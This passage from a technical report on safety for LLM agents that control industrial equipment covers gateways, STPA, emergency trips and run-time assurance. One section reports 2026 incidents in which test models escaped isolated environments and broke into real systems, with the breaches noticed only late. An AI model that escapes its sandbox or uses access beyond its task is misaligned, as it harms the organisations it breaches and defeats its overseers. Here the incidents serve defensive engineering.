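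Formal checks are still useful. In this workflow, programs for 11 of the 100 tasks passed all their generated checks, and they succeeded in 37 of 40 cases without breaking a safety rule. The three failures appear to be the three conditions of the X22 program. The other programs did worse, and 69 ran out of time during verification. The verified tasks may have been simpler, so the comparison does not prove that verification made the difference.

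An engineer who compares the program with its checks will find that they agree. To catch the mistake, the engineer has to compare the program with an independent source, such as the equipment manual, a simulation or the machine itself. On the real machine, the gripper would stand still with no alarm while the program waited for a signal that never changed.

### A correct action at the wrong time

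A command that was right when the agent chose it can be wrong by the time it arrives. Suppose the depot's belt has stopped and the agent, seeing no obstruction, orders a restart. A network fault delays the message by three minutes, and the belt restarts while a worker is reaching in to straighten a crate.

Shorter delays matter on faster equipment. If an LLM takes five seconds to answer, a belt running at 0.4 metres per second has moved every crate 2 metres, so an instruction to divert "the crate at the scanner" would divert a different crate. Chigullapally and colleagues describe a similar risk that a quality-control system may skip inspections and let faulty products through if its vision model processes images more slowly than the line moves.

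Slow processes have the opposite problem, because the agent can act again before its first action has taken effect. For example, a furnace is at 180°C and the target is 200°C. Each change to the gas supply takes ten minutes to show in the temperature, but the agent checks every five minutes.

| Time | Reading | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 180°C | Adds enough gas for 20 degrees |
| 5 minutes | 180°C | Adds enough gas for another 20 degrees |
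| 10 minutes | 200°C | Does nothing |
| 15 minutes | 220°C | Cuts gas by 20 degrees' worth |
| 20 minutes | 220°C | Cuts gas by another 20 degrees' worth |
| 25 minutes | 200°C | Does nothing |
| 30 minutes | 180°C | Starts again |

Each decision would be correct if the agent had not already made the earlier ones. It is like an agent that orders boxes without counting those already on the way. Its swings come from the delay between acting and seeing the result, which also causes the bullwhip effect. Checking more often makes the swings worse unless the agent keeps track of changes whose effects have not yet shown up.

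Signs of bad timing include swings around a target and data that is too old for the task. A five-minute-old temperature reading is recent enough for a warehouse but useless for a conveyor belt. An ordinary program can calculate the age of the data if every reading and command is stamped with its creation time. Without those timestamps, investigators may find the right readings and commands in the right order in the log and still be unable to explain the accident.

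### An error that spreads

In a plant with several agents, one agent can record another's guess as fact. Suppose a monitoring agent writes that a bearing on station 3 is "probably" overheating. A planning agent summarises this as "station 3 has a failed bearing" and moves the work to station 4. A purchasing agent then orders a bearing. The plant now has three records that seem to support one another, but all three rest on one uncertain reading. Loskyll's proposed group of agents, where one finds a cause and another adjusts the machinery, would need protection against this.

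The sign that an error has spread between agents is that they agree without independent evidence. If all their records trace back to the same sensor or message, agreement from more agents doesn't confirm the conclusion. Each agent therefore has to pass on the source and uncertainty along with its conclusion.

Copies of the same software can make the same mistake at the same time without communicating. Suppose each of a company's 1,000 robots is out of action on one day in a thousand. If their faults are independent, about one robot fails each day, and a small repair team can cope. If the faults come from shared software, all 1,000 robots may run for years and then fail on the same morning. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so a supplier's figure for it can't be used to tell them apart.

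An insulin pump's phone app shows how this can happen through a part that looks harmless. Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of its t:connect app for iPhones on 12 February 2024. The app displays information from the pump and offers limited control. According to FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, the new version could harm users in this way:

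1. The app crashed, and the phone's operating system started it again.
2. The cycle repeated from time to time, and the app communicated far too often with the pump over Bluetooth.
3. The extra communication drained the pump's battery.
4. The pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin.

Without insulin, glucose can rise to a life-threatening level. The recall covered 85,863 devices in the United States, with 224 injuries and no deaths reported by 15 April 2024. The fault was in the app, not in the algorithm that calculates doses, and testing only whether the app sent wrong commands would have missed it.

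A single user would notice a battery that ran down early, which has many possible causes. Only somebody who could compare many users would see the clearer sign, that people who had installed the same version had the same complaint. Companies that run a fleet of agents or robots therefore need to record which version each one runs and count faults by version.

The repair also took several attempts. Tandem told users in March to install version 2.7.1, but in August it warned that batteries might still be running down and released version 2.8.2. FDA's recall record shows that in October, almost eight months after the faulty version came out, Tandem told users to delete the app and install it again. The record lists a change in the software's design as the cause of the problem.

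### Action outside the assigned task

An agent can also do something nobody asked for. In the depot, an agent assigned to clear station 3 might find that it also has access to station 4, and stop station 4's line to free the packers there. Every command could be valid for the equipment that receives it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got around the isolation and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). OpenAI says their actions conflicted with the goals of their tasks. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate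 them from one another.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs (PBS News, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a low rate, but it cannot be applied to a factory, because the tests gave the models hacking tasks, which a warehouse agent would not have, and the systems they reached were computers, not industrial machines. The incidents do show that a capable model can get past a boundary its developers thought was closed, and an instruction to work only on station 3 is a much weaker boundary.

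These incidents were also discovered late. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, because its monitoring failed to alert the researchers. Anthropic found its incidents by going back through old records. A week may be soon enough to limit the damage from copied data, but it is far too late when an agent is controlling a pump or an oven. The warning sign is a connection or a command to equipment that the task does not involve. The record of it has to come from the network or the equipment, because an agent's own report may leave it out.

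People can also use AI to cause physical damage on purpose. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a laboratory test in which AI models met all eight attack goals on an isolated industrial system, with human approval before any physical action.

### Why physical errors are harder to put right

An agent that controls equipment can make errors that no command will undo, whereas a file deleted by an office agent can usually be restored from a copy. Running a conveyor backwards does not put a fallen crate back on it, and no command can separate two chemicals that have reacted. Even a failed attempt that does no damage changes the starting point for the next one. Kim and colleagues reset the simulated plant before every case, so each program started with the workpiece in a known position. On a real line, the first attempt may leave the workpiece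 lying at an angle, and the agent then has to solve a problem that was not in the test. Letting an agent try again works well for software, but with equipment it is safe only where the first failure is harmless.

Machines also keep moving after a command to stop. For a vehicle with steady braking:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second and, when braking, slows by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2 metres to brake. If a local sensor triggers the brakes after 0.1 seconds, the robot stops within 2.2 metres. If the stop depends on an LLM that takes three seconds to respond, the robot travels 8 metres. At twice the speed, the braking distance alone is 8 metres. Similarly, an oven stays hot after the gas is off, and insulin already under the skin continues to act.

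A physical process also continues while an agent is thinking or out of contact. If the cooling fails in a container of medicine at 5°C, the medicine spoils above 8°C, and the temperature rises by one degree every 20 minutes, the operator has an hour to act. If the agent notices after 15 minutes and a technician then needs 50 minutes to get there, the technician arrives five minutes too late, even though the agent made the right decision. Doing nothing is often the cautious choice for software, but here the medicine would also have spoiled.

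Some damage lasts long after its cause has gone. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided at a warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) reports damage to less than 1% of the grid on which the robots run, and no injuries. It does not explain the collision, so the fire cannot be assigned to any of the six routes, but the consequences are much better documented.

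Around 800 staff left the building before the fire brigade arrived. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that about 100 firefighters tackled the "deep-seated" fire, which took more than 13 hours to bring under control. Staff were delivering orders from the site again within two days. But according to InternetRetailing's *Erith fulfilment centre fire costs Ocado an estimated £35m in lost revenue* (2021), Ocado's online grocery business lost around 300,000 orders because it had to cancel deliveries and had fewer slots for new customers. The business did not expect the site to return to full capacity until the end of November, more than four months after the three machines collided.

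Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cyber security at Siemens Energy, makes a similar comparison in POWER. He calls the 2026 agent incidents near-misses for infrastructure, and contrasts the minutes AI needs to exploit a weakness with the months operators need to recover. Although his company has a commercial interest in the subject, what happened at Erith supports his point about recovery. Some robots were back at work within ten days, but no software update could have replaced the damaged part of the grid.

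## Deciding what the agent may command

Before connecting an agent to any equipment, an operator has to decide which commands it may give, because physical errors are hard to undo. The main example from here on is a heated vessel in a chemical plant, where an agent chooses the temperature and a PLC runs the heater to match. The contents normally stay between 70 and 80°C, and above 90°C they give off a toxic vapour. The agent sends 10 commands an hour for 8,000 hours a year, or 80,000 commands a year. These figures and the limits in the examples below are assumptions.

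A person could approve a command every six minutes, but would have little time for anything else and would probably stop reading the commands closely. Without that person, safety has to depend mostly on fixed limits, and the operator needs a systematic way to choose them.

### From losses to limits

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding out how a system could cause harm, even if all its parts work as designed. That suits agents, because a PLC that holds a wrong setpoint is working perfectly. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains the method, which would go like this for the vessel:

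1. Name the losses to avoid. Here they are injury to people and a ruined batch. Thomas, in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, names a similar pair for a chemical reactor: deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss.
2. Name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. "The contents are above 90°C" is a hazard. "The sensor has failed" is only one possible cause, and a team that starts from causes can easily miss others.
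3. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. A supervisor sets the agent's goals, the agent sends setpoints to the PLC, the PLC controls the heater, and temperature readings return. The diagram should also include the technician who can switch the heater to manual, because the agent may not know about that.
4. List the unsafe commands, using the four types in the table below.
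5. Turn each unsafe command into a limit.

| Type of unsafe command | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The agent raises the temperature while the stirrer is off, so some of the contents get hotter than the sensor shows | No increase unless the stirrer is running |
| Not given when needed | The agent stops responding and leaves the vessel at 84°C as the contents begin to produce their own heat | After 20 minutes without a valid command, a conventional program sets 70°C and calls an operator |
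| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | An increase meant for one batch arrives after the next batch has started | Every command names its batch and expires after 60 seconds |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | The agent keeps the contents at 84°C until they break down | No more than two hours above 80°C |

Each entry needs a context, because setting 80°C, for example, is normal with the stirrer on but dangerous with it off. The context must be the plant's actual condition, not what the agent believes it to be. "The agent raises the temperature because it thinks the stirrer is on" describes a cause, which belongs to a later step where the team asks why each unsafe command might happen. The team can use the six routes of error in the previous section as a checklist for that step.

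Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe command on the list even if an emergency trip would cut the heater, since the safeguard might fail or might not suit the situation. They also say that the four types cover every way a command can be unsafe. A particular plant's list can still have gaps, because somebody has to think of the contexts in which a command would be unsafe.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to language-model agents. In its example, an agent that resolves calendar clashes finds that a user has booked treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting but reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. Reading a calendar and sending an email are harmless on their own, so checking each tool separately would miss the problem. The vessel has similar combinations,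 such as stopping the stirrer to take a sample and then raising the temperature.

Doshi and colleagues turn the hazards into rules that a program outside the agent would enforce. The program would block some sequences of actions, require others, allow safe ones and ask the user about the rest. They tested the rules in a formal model by searching every sequence up to a fixed length. The search found leaks without the rules and none with them. They had not yet built the program for a working agent.

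An LLM can help draft an STPA, but the drafting tool needs checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and lists hazards including a tampered plant description that steers the analysis and a report issued with known errors. People who work with the vessel should check the draft, especially for missing contexts such as cleaning and repairs.

### Four levels of authority

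Most connections between an agent and a plant give it one of four levels of authority.

| Authority | What the agent can do | How its mistake reaches the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Receive readings and write summaries | Somebody relies on a wrong summary |
| Advise | Recommend 78°C | An operator enters a wrong recommendation |
| Change setpoints within a range | Set any temperature from 60 to 85°C | Directly, but within the range |
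| Change programs | Rewrite the PLC's instructions | Directly, and the mistake may remove other limits |

The connection, rather than an instruction to the agent, should enforce read-only access. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the AI system has no permanent way into the plant.

Once the agent moves from advising to changing setpoints, a person no longer approves each change. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of LLMs in control systems, finds the best compromise between capability and guarantees in designs where an LLM adjusts the parameters of an existing certified controller within explicit bounds. Letting the agent change a setpoint within a range follows the same principle. However, the survey notes that researchers have barely analysed how controllers behave when an LLM keeps changing their targets. That is a good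 reason to limit how often and how far the agent can change them.

An agent with minimal oversight should not be able to change PLC programs. If it can, it can delete the range check that made its other commands acceptable, and earlier tests of the PLC no longer apply. Kersting and Benndorf's programming assistant leaves this step to an engineer.

### What the government agencies advise

Nine cyber security and law enforcement agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on 3 December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the Purdue model to list established and potential uses of AI:

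| Purdue level | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|
| 0: sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or reveal unusual behaviour |
| 1: PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2: supervision of one line or process | Models that find early signs of a fault and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Predicting maintenance needs and giving operators recommendations |
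| 4 and 5: business networks | Agents and LLMs that improve business processes, and analysis of plant data |

The vessel's agent changes a setpoint at Level 2, which goes beyond the uses in the table. The agencies do not rule this out, but they advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. They also want thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation, and logs that distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines.

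Their firmest warning is that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because it can be unreliable and can invent information. Choosing 76°C over 78°C to improve the yield is a production decision if something else keeps the vessel safe, and a safety decision if nothing else does.

The second document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), covers agents in general. In it, ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They advise starting with little autonomy and increasing it gradually. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Software should check the agent's permissions at every request, because a permission that was right at start-up may be wrong an hour later. The agencies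 also recommend STPA.

Heating a toxic substance is not obviously low-risk. Limits and independent protection might reduce the risk enough, but the operator would have to show that they do. The December guidance is voluntary. In May the agencies prioritized "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", but an operator may be under commercial pressure to put efficiency first.

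### Sorting actions by reversibility and speed

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. With physical equipment, how quickly an action happens also matters, because a person can't cancel it afterwards.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | How fast it takes effect | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the temperature by 2°C | Yes, by letting the vessel cool | Minutes | The agent acts alone within limits |
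| Change the stirrer speed | Yes | Seconds | The agent acts alone, but only after an automatic check, as a person would be too slow |
| Keep the batch at 84°C overnight | No, the contents break down | Hours | The agent notifies a person, who has time to cancel |
| Add a catalyst | No | Seconds | A person approves it first |

The same action can belong in different rows under different conditions. Raising the temperature by 2°C is easy to undo at 72°C, but at 88°C it might start a reaction that produces its own heat, and switching off the heater would not be enough to reverse it. Small reversible steps can also add up to a large irreversible change, so the operator has to limit their total as well as the size of each.

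### The command gateway

A command gateway is a conventional program between the agent and the controllers that rejects commands outside fixed limits. It works only if the agent has no other route to the equipment. When the vessel's agent sends "set 78°C", the gateway makes these checks:

1. The command is on the allowed list. For this agent the list contains only "set temperature", so the gateway would reject "add catalyst" or "stop stirrer".
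2. The command is for the current batch and less than 60 seconds old.
3. The value is between 60 and 85°C.
4. The increase is no more than 2°C, and the total increase over the past hour is no more than 6°C. Without the hourly limit, ten permitted steps could take the vessel from 65 to 85°C in an hour.
5. The stirrer is running, the readings are recent, and two temperature sensors agree to within 2°C.
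6. Nobody has changed the setpoint by hand in the past 30 minutes. Otherwise the agent might undo a correction that an operator had just made.

If the command passes, the gateway writes 78 to the PLC, reads the value back to confirm it arrived, and records the result. It also records refused commands.

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a working gateway of this kind, which controls an LLM agent's access to an air-drying plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant uses commercial equipment and an ordinary PLC. The gateway has an allowed list and permitted ranges, and it checks for recent changes by people. It also limits the size of each change, the totals per hour and overall, and the time between changes.

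Refusing a command can be unsafe. If the vessel is at 86°C and the agent commands 70°C, a 2°C limit on changes in both directions would keep the vessel hot for longer. The limits in step 4 therefore apply only to increases, and a decrease shouldn't have to pass the stirrer check either. The operator has to go through the "not given when needed" row of the STPA table for the gateway as well as for the agent.

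Experimental systems often lack these checks. *From Detection to Action* (2026) finds that few agents designed to respond to faults in process plants test an action against interlocks, operating limits and the physics of the process before carrying it out.

### Why the gateway needs the plant's current state

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) shows why a language model used as the gateway, and told to block anything dangerous, cannot do so reliably if it sees only the command. In one of the paper's test systems, "Switch the heater on" is acceptable when the tank is at 40°C and unacceptable at 92°C. The words are identical, so no model, however capable, can reliably give the right answer both times without knowing the temperature.

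In a test of four language models on 15 pairs of cases, a model scored a point only if it allowed the safe case in a pair and denied the unsafe one.

| What judged the command | Command only | With the safety rules | With the rules and current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Conventional program | Not tested | Not tested | 15 |

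The conventional program applies the same rules that defined the correct answers, so its perfect score is not independent evidence of safety. The score does show that the rules and the state contain enough information to decide. The models are small and mostly old, and newer ones would probably do better with the state. But a plant that already has the rules and the state in a usable form can use an ordinary program, which applies the rules the same way every time.

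As with the warning scores for hospital patients, an overall accuracy figure would have hidden the problem. Given only the commands, Mistral Small denied all 50 test cases and was still right in 66% of them, because 33 of them were unsafe. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier for test results on the same command in both safe and unsafe conditions.

The gateway also needs a rule for when information is missing. Normally, it should refuse any increase. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach with robots that serve people. It instructs an LLM to flag anything unknown about the person, such as age or mobility, rather than assume it is harmless.

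### Whether tight limits remove the benefit

If a process is steady, the plant should use a conventional controller. An agent that may move one temperature by only 2°C at a time may offer little more than a thermostat, at a higher cost. CISA and ASD's ACSC also tell operators to consider established technology before AI. Agents are supposed to be useful in unusual situations, but that is also when a gateway will refuse the most commands.

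But the gateway limits only what the agent can do to the vessel. The agent might still read laboratory results, maintenance notes and energy prices before choosing 74 or 79°C, which a thermostat cannot do. The learned controller in Yokkaichi operates only two valves, yet its owners report a large saving in steam. In the beer game, a spending limit made the ordering agents cheaper to run.

Joo and Kim also tested LLM agents on real equipment. Agents working through the gateway brought the plant to its target range in 12 of 14 runs. Fourteen runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, which could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 98%, but they show that an agent can do useful work within strict limits.

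Limits sometimes block acceptable commands, and the operator can measure how often. If the vessel's gateway wrongly refuses 2% of commands, it will make 1,600 wrong refusals a year, or about five per operating day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 130 hours a year. If the reviews show that one limit causes most of the wrong refusals, engineers can repeat the analysis for that limit and perhaps relax it.

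Limiting what the agent may command means giving up some benefits. If the agent is valuable only when it can raise the temperature above 85°C or add catalyst on its own, a person should approve those actions, or the plant should do without the agent. Doshi and colleagues accept the same trade-off and say that some high-stakes settings may have to exclude agents.

### How many dangerous commands get through

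Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the agent's commands is wrong, and that 1 wrong command in 20 is dangerous, meaning that it would take the contents above 90°C if nothing stopped it:

80,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 = 4 dangerous commands a year

A gateway that stops 9 in 10 of them lets one through every two and a half years on average, and an emergency trip would have to deal with it.

This calculation assumes that the gateway is equally likely to catch every dangerous command. Suppose instead that a technician calibrates both temperature sensors with the same faulty instrument, and both read 8°C low. The agent requests 84°C in small, permitted steps. The sensors agree and each requested value is within the range, so the gateway accepts every step. The PLC heats the vessel until the sensors show 84°C, when the contents are actually at 92°C. The gateway will miss every command like this because it relies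 on the same wrong readings as the agent.

If a share s of the dangerous commands has a cause that also defeats the gateway, the number that gets through is:

4 × (s + 0.1 × (1 − s))

| Share with a common cause | Dangerous commands that get through per year | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 0.76 | 16 months |
| 50% | 2.2 | 5.5 months |
| All | 4 | 3 months |

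If 10% of the dangerous commands have a common cause, the number that gets through nearly doubles, from 0.4 to 0.76 a year. Improving the gateway's ordinary checks then helps less. If the gateway stopped 99 in 100 of the other dangerous commands, the total would fall to 0.44 a year. With no common causes, the same improvement would reduce it to 0.04.

Common-cause failures are especially likely when one language model checks another. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest using a second agent to validate new tasks, but operators should not count it as an independent check. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that they were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even though they were not shown its source. Using a different company's model may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)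 found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

A better agent can also make its checker less effective. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), weaker models' mistakes tend to be more obvious, such as self-contradictions, which checking models reject most easily. Something similar could happen with a conventional gateway. Suppose a new model halves the vessel agent's dangerous commands from 4 to 2 a year, mainly by no longer asking for temperatures outside the range. The remaining errors are harder to detect, and the gateway stops only 6 in 10 of them instead of 9 in 10. The number that gets through then rises from 0.4 to 0.8 a year. The operator therefore has to test the gateway on mistakes the current agent actually makes, and test it again whenever the model changes.

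## Building protection that does not depend on the agent

The gateway in the vessel example lets about 0.4 dangerous commands a year through to the heater. A safety function must then keep the contents below 90°C, even if the agent, the gateway and the PLC are all wrong at once. This function is an emergency trip with three parts: a temperature sensor, a small safety controller that compares the reading with a fixed limit, and a contactor (a heavy-duty switch in the heater's power supply). The vessel's figures are still assumptions.

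The limit has to allow for heating that continues after the power goes off. At full power the heater warms the contents by 1.5°C a minute, and its hot jacket keeps warming them at that rate for about two minutes after shutoff, which adds 3°C. If the trip acts at 86°C, the contents peak at 89°C. No command can produce more heat than full power, so this calculation still holds if somebody gives the agent a new model.

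### What the trip must not share

A trip is little use if the fault behind a dangerous command also disables the trip. In the earlier example, a faulty calibration instrument made both of the gateway's sensors read 8°C low. A trip with its own accurate sensor would still cut the power at 86°C. If a technician had calibrated the trip's sensor with the same faulty instrument, the trip would not cut the power until the contents reached 94°C.

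The trip also needs its own contactor. If it shares one with the PLC and the contacts weld together, neither can turn the heater off. The trip needs its own controller too, because a fault that freezes the PLC would also freeze a trip programmed inside it.

An agent that can reach the trip's settings over the network could raise the limit from 86 to 96°C. After the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, a password looks like weak protection against this. The trip is safer if it sends its readings to the plant network but accepts changes only from a person standing at the cabinet with a key.

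### How reliable the trip has to be

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL) on two scales. According to *Functional Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), the low-demand scale is for functions that have to act less than once a year on average. The other scale is for functions that act once a year or more, or that work continuously as part of normal operation.

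| SIL | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as an interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | One in 11 to 110 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | One in 110 to 1,100 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | One in 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | One in 11,000 to 110,000 years |

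Suppose the operator accepts one toxic release in 10,000 years. With 0.4 demands a year, the trip's allowed chance of failure is:

0.0001 accidents a year / 0.4 demands a year = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000

That is in the SIL 3 band, but a SIL 3 certificate alone would not be enough. A trip that fails on 1 demand in 2,000 is also SIL 3, and it would allow an accident every 5,000 years.

Much of the risk comes from hidden faults. Suppose one channel (a sensor, a controller and a contactor) develops such a fault once in a million hours, and technicians find it only when they test the trip. On average, the fault will have been present for half the time between tests. With yearly tests, the chance that the trip will not work when needed is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044, or about 1 in 230.

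A second channel that can also cut the power helps a great deal, unless one cause disables both. If λ is the fault rate of a channel, τ the time between tests and β the share of faults that hit both channels, the chance of failure is approximately:

βλτ/2 + ((1 − β)λτ)²/3

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, use 10% as a conservative value for β. The results for the vessel are:

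| Trip | Tested once a year | Tested every six months |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 230 | 1 in 460 |
| Two channels, 10% of faults shared | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Two channels, no shared faults | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 160,000 |

Two channels tested every six months just meet the target. Shared faults account for more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk of failure, so a third identical channel would hardly help. Using a different type of sensor in one channel and calibrating it with a different instrument would probably help more.

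These figures leave out some failures, such as a technician typing 96 instead of 86. Lundteigen explains that this is one reason for having SILs as well as probabilities. A higher SIL also brings stricter rules for the design, the software and the working procedures.

### What changes without the gateway

Without the gateway, the trip faces 4 demands a year, which is above the limit for the low-demand scale, so the operator has to count dangerous failures per hour instead. Testing twice a year then gives much less protection, because a dangerous command would usually arrive before the next test could reveal a hidden fault. The target of one accident in 10,000 years, with 8,000 operating hours a year, is 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, at the strict end of SIL 3. Faults shared by the trip's two channels alone occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, eight times the target. Automatic self-tests that find most faults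 within seconds might close this gap, at extra cost.

The gateway therefore makes the trip much easier to build, but the operator can assume only limited protection from it. Stopping 9 dangerous commands in 10 puts the gateway at the very bottom of the SIL scale. If the operator wanted to count on it to stop 99 in 100, the gateway would itself need a SIL and would have to meet the design and testing rules that come with one.

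The demand rate is the least certain number in the calculation, because it depends on how often the agent makes dangerous mistakes. If a new model made three times as many, the rate would rise to 1.2 a year and the trip would be rated on the wrong scale. Heater and PLC faults add demands too. The operator should therefore log every trip. At 0.4 demands a year, three in one year would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so three trips in a year are a good reason to stop the agent and redo the calculation.

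### Handing control to a simpler controller

The trip protects people by interrupting production. Run-time assurance acts earlier. A monitor checks a complex controller and switches to a simple, verified one while there is still time to recover. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this approach in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation from Sha's group, says the resulting Simplex architecture combines the safety of the simple controller with the features of the complex one.

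In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo says that a simple and reliable core matters more than having different components. That counts against using a second language model as the backup, because it may differ from the first but is just as complex.

For the vessel, the simple controller could be an ordinary program that brings the contents back to 70°C and holds them there. The monitor would work like this:

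1. It reads the temperature and how fast it is rising.
2. It adds two minutes of further rise, because the jacket stays hot. At 80°C and 1°C a minute, the predicted peak is 82°C.
3. If the predicted peak reaches 85.5°C, the simple controller takes over, before the trip has to act.

At full power the handover comes at 82.5°C, but if the contents are warming at only 0.25°C a minute, the agent can keep control up to 85°C. The engineers also need to know how long the jacket stays hot. If it could be either two or four minutes, they must assume four, which lowers the full-power handover to 79.5°C.

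*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this loss of freedom. The system has several verified controllers for a mobile robot and calculates during operation which states each one could still recover from. In tests, it kept the robot safe despite injected faults and protected a learned controller that imitated recorded behaviour. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes two other systems that pair deep learning with a safe controller.

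Interest in this approach has grown because nobody can fully verify large learned systems in advance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using failures found in testing to set the monitor's thresholds. But *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) finds that AI systems built on large general models typically lack the certified operating region and verified fallback that Simplex needs.

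Run-time assurance also tends to cover only immediate physical danger. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that in autonomous driving it mainly prevents collisions and unsafe manoeuvres, and does not check whether a high-level command still lets the vehicle complete its mission. Similarly, a hospital robot could stop for every visitor and still take a blood sample to the wrong ward.

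### When the agent can be replaced

Separate protection should in principle let a company change the agent's model without repeating the whole safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove when this works. The agent must have no route to the equipment except through the gate, and a certified fallback must exist. The gate must also work out the full set of acceptable commands from the state of the plant, and none of those commands may be unsafe.

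Many gates instead judge each proposed command separately, which is weaker than it looks. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands, and an agent that has been refused keeps proposing different ones, all unsafe. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is:

1 − 0.95ᵏ after k attempts, which is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50

The agent doesn't need to be malicious for this to happen, since planning agents normally try again after a refusal. Retrying changes nothing if the gate always makes the same error, but real gates probably fall somewhere in between.

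The vessel's gateway follows fixed rules, so an agent can't get a rejected command accepted by repeating it. Its remaining weakness is that it relies on readings that can be wrong. When they are, the rules allow some unsafe commands, and how many get through depends on what the agent requests. Changing the model can therefore change that number, but the trip's 86°C limit can stay the same.

Wan and colleagues also calculate how much missing information limits a gate. Suppose the sensors give identical readings at 84°C and 92°C, but more heat is acceptable only at 84°C. A gate that wrongly allows heating in at most 1% of the unsafe cases can then allow it in at most 1% of the safe ones, and improving on this requires another sensor.

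### Slowing down before the limit

A control barrier function restricts a controller more tightly as it approaches a limit. Engineers first choose a quantity h that is positive while the system is safe. For the vessel this is the distance from the limit, h = 90 − T, where T is the temperature. They then require that h never shrinks faster than a fixed fraction a of itself per minute:

dh/dt ≥ −a × h, which means heating rate ≤ a × (90 − T)

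With a = 0.1 per minute, the limits are:

| Temperature | Fastest permitted heating |
|---|---|
| 70°C | 2°C a minute |
| 80°C | 1°C a minute |
| 85°C | 0.5°C a minute |
| 89°C | 0.1°C a minute |

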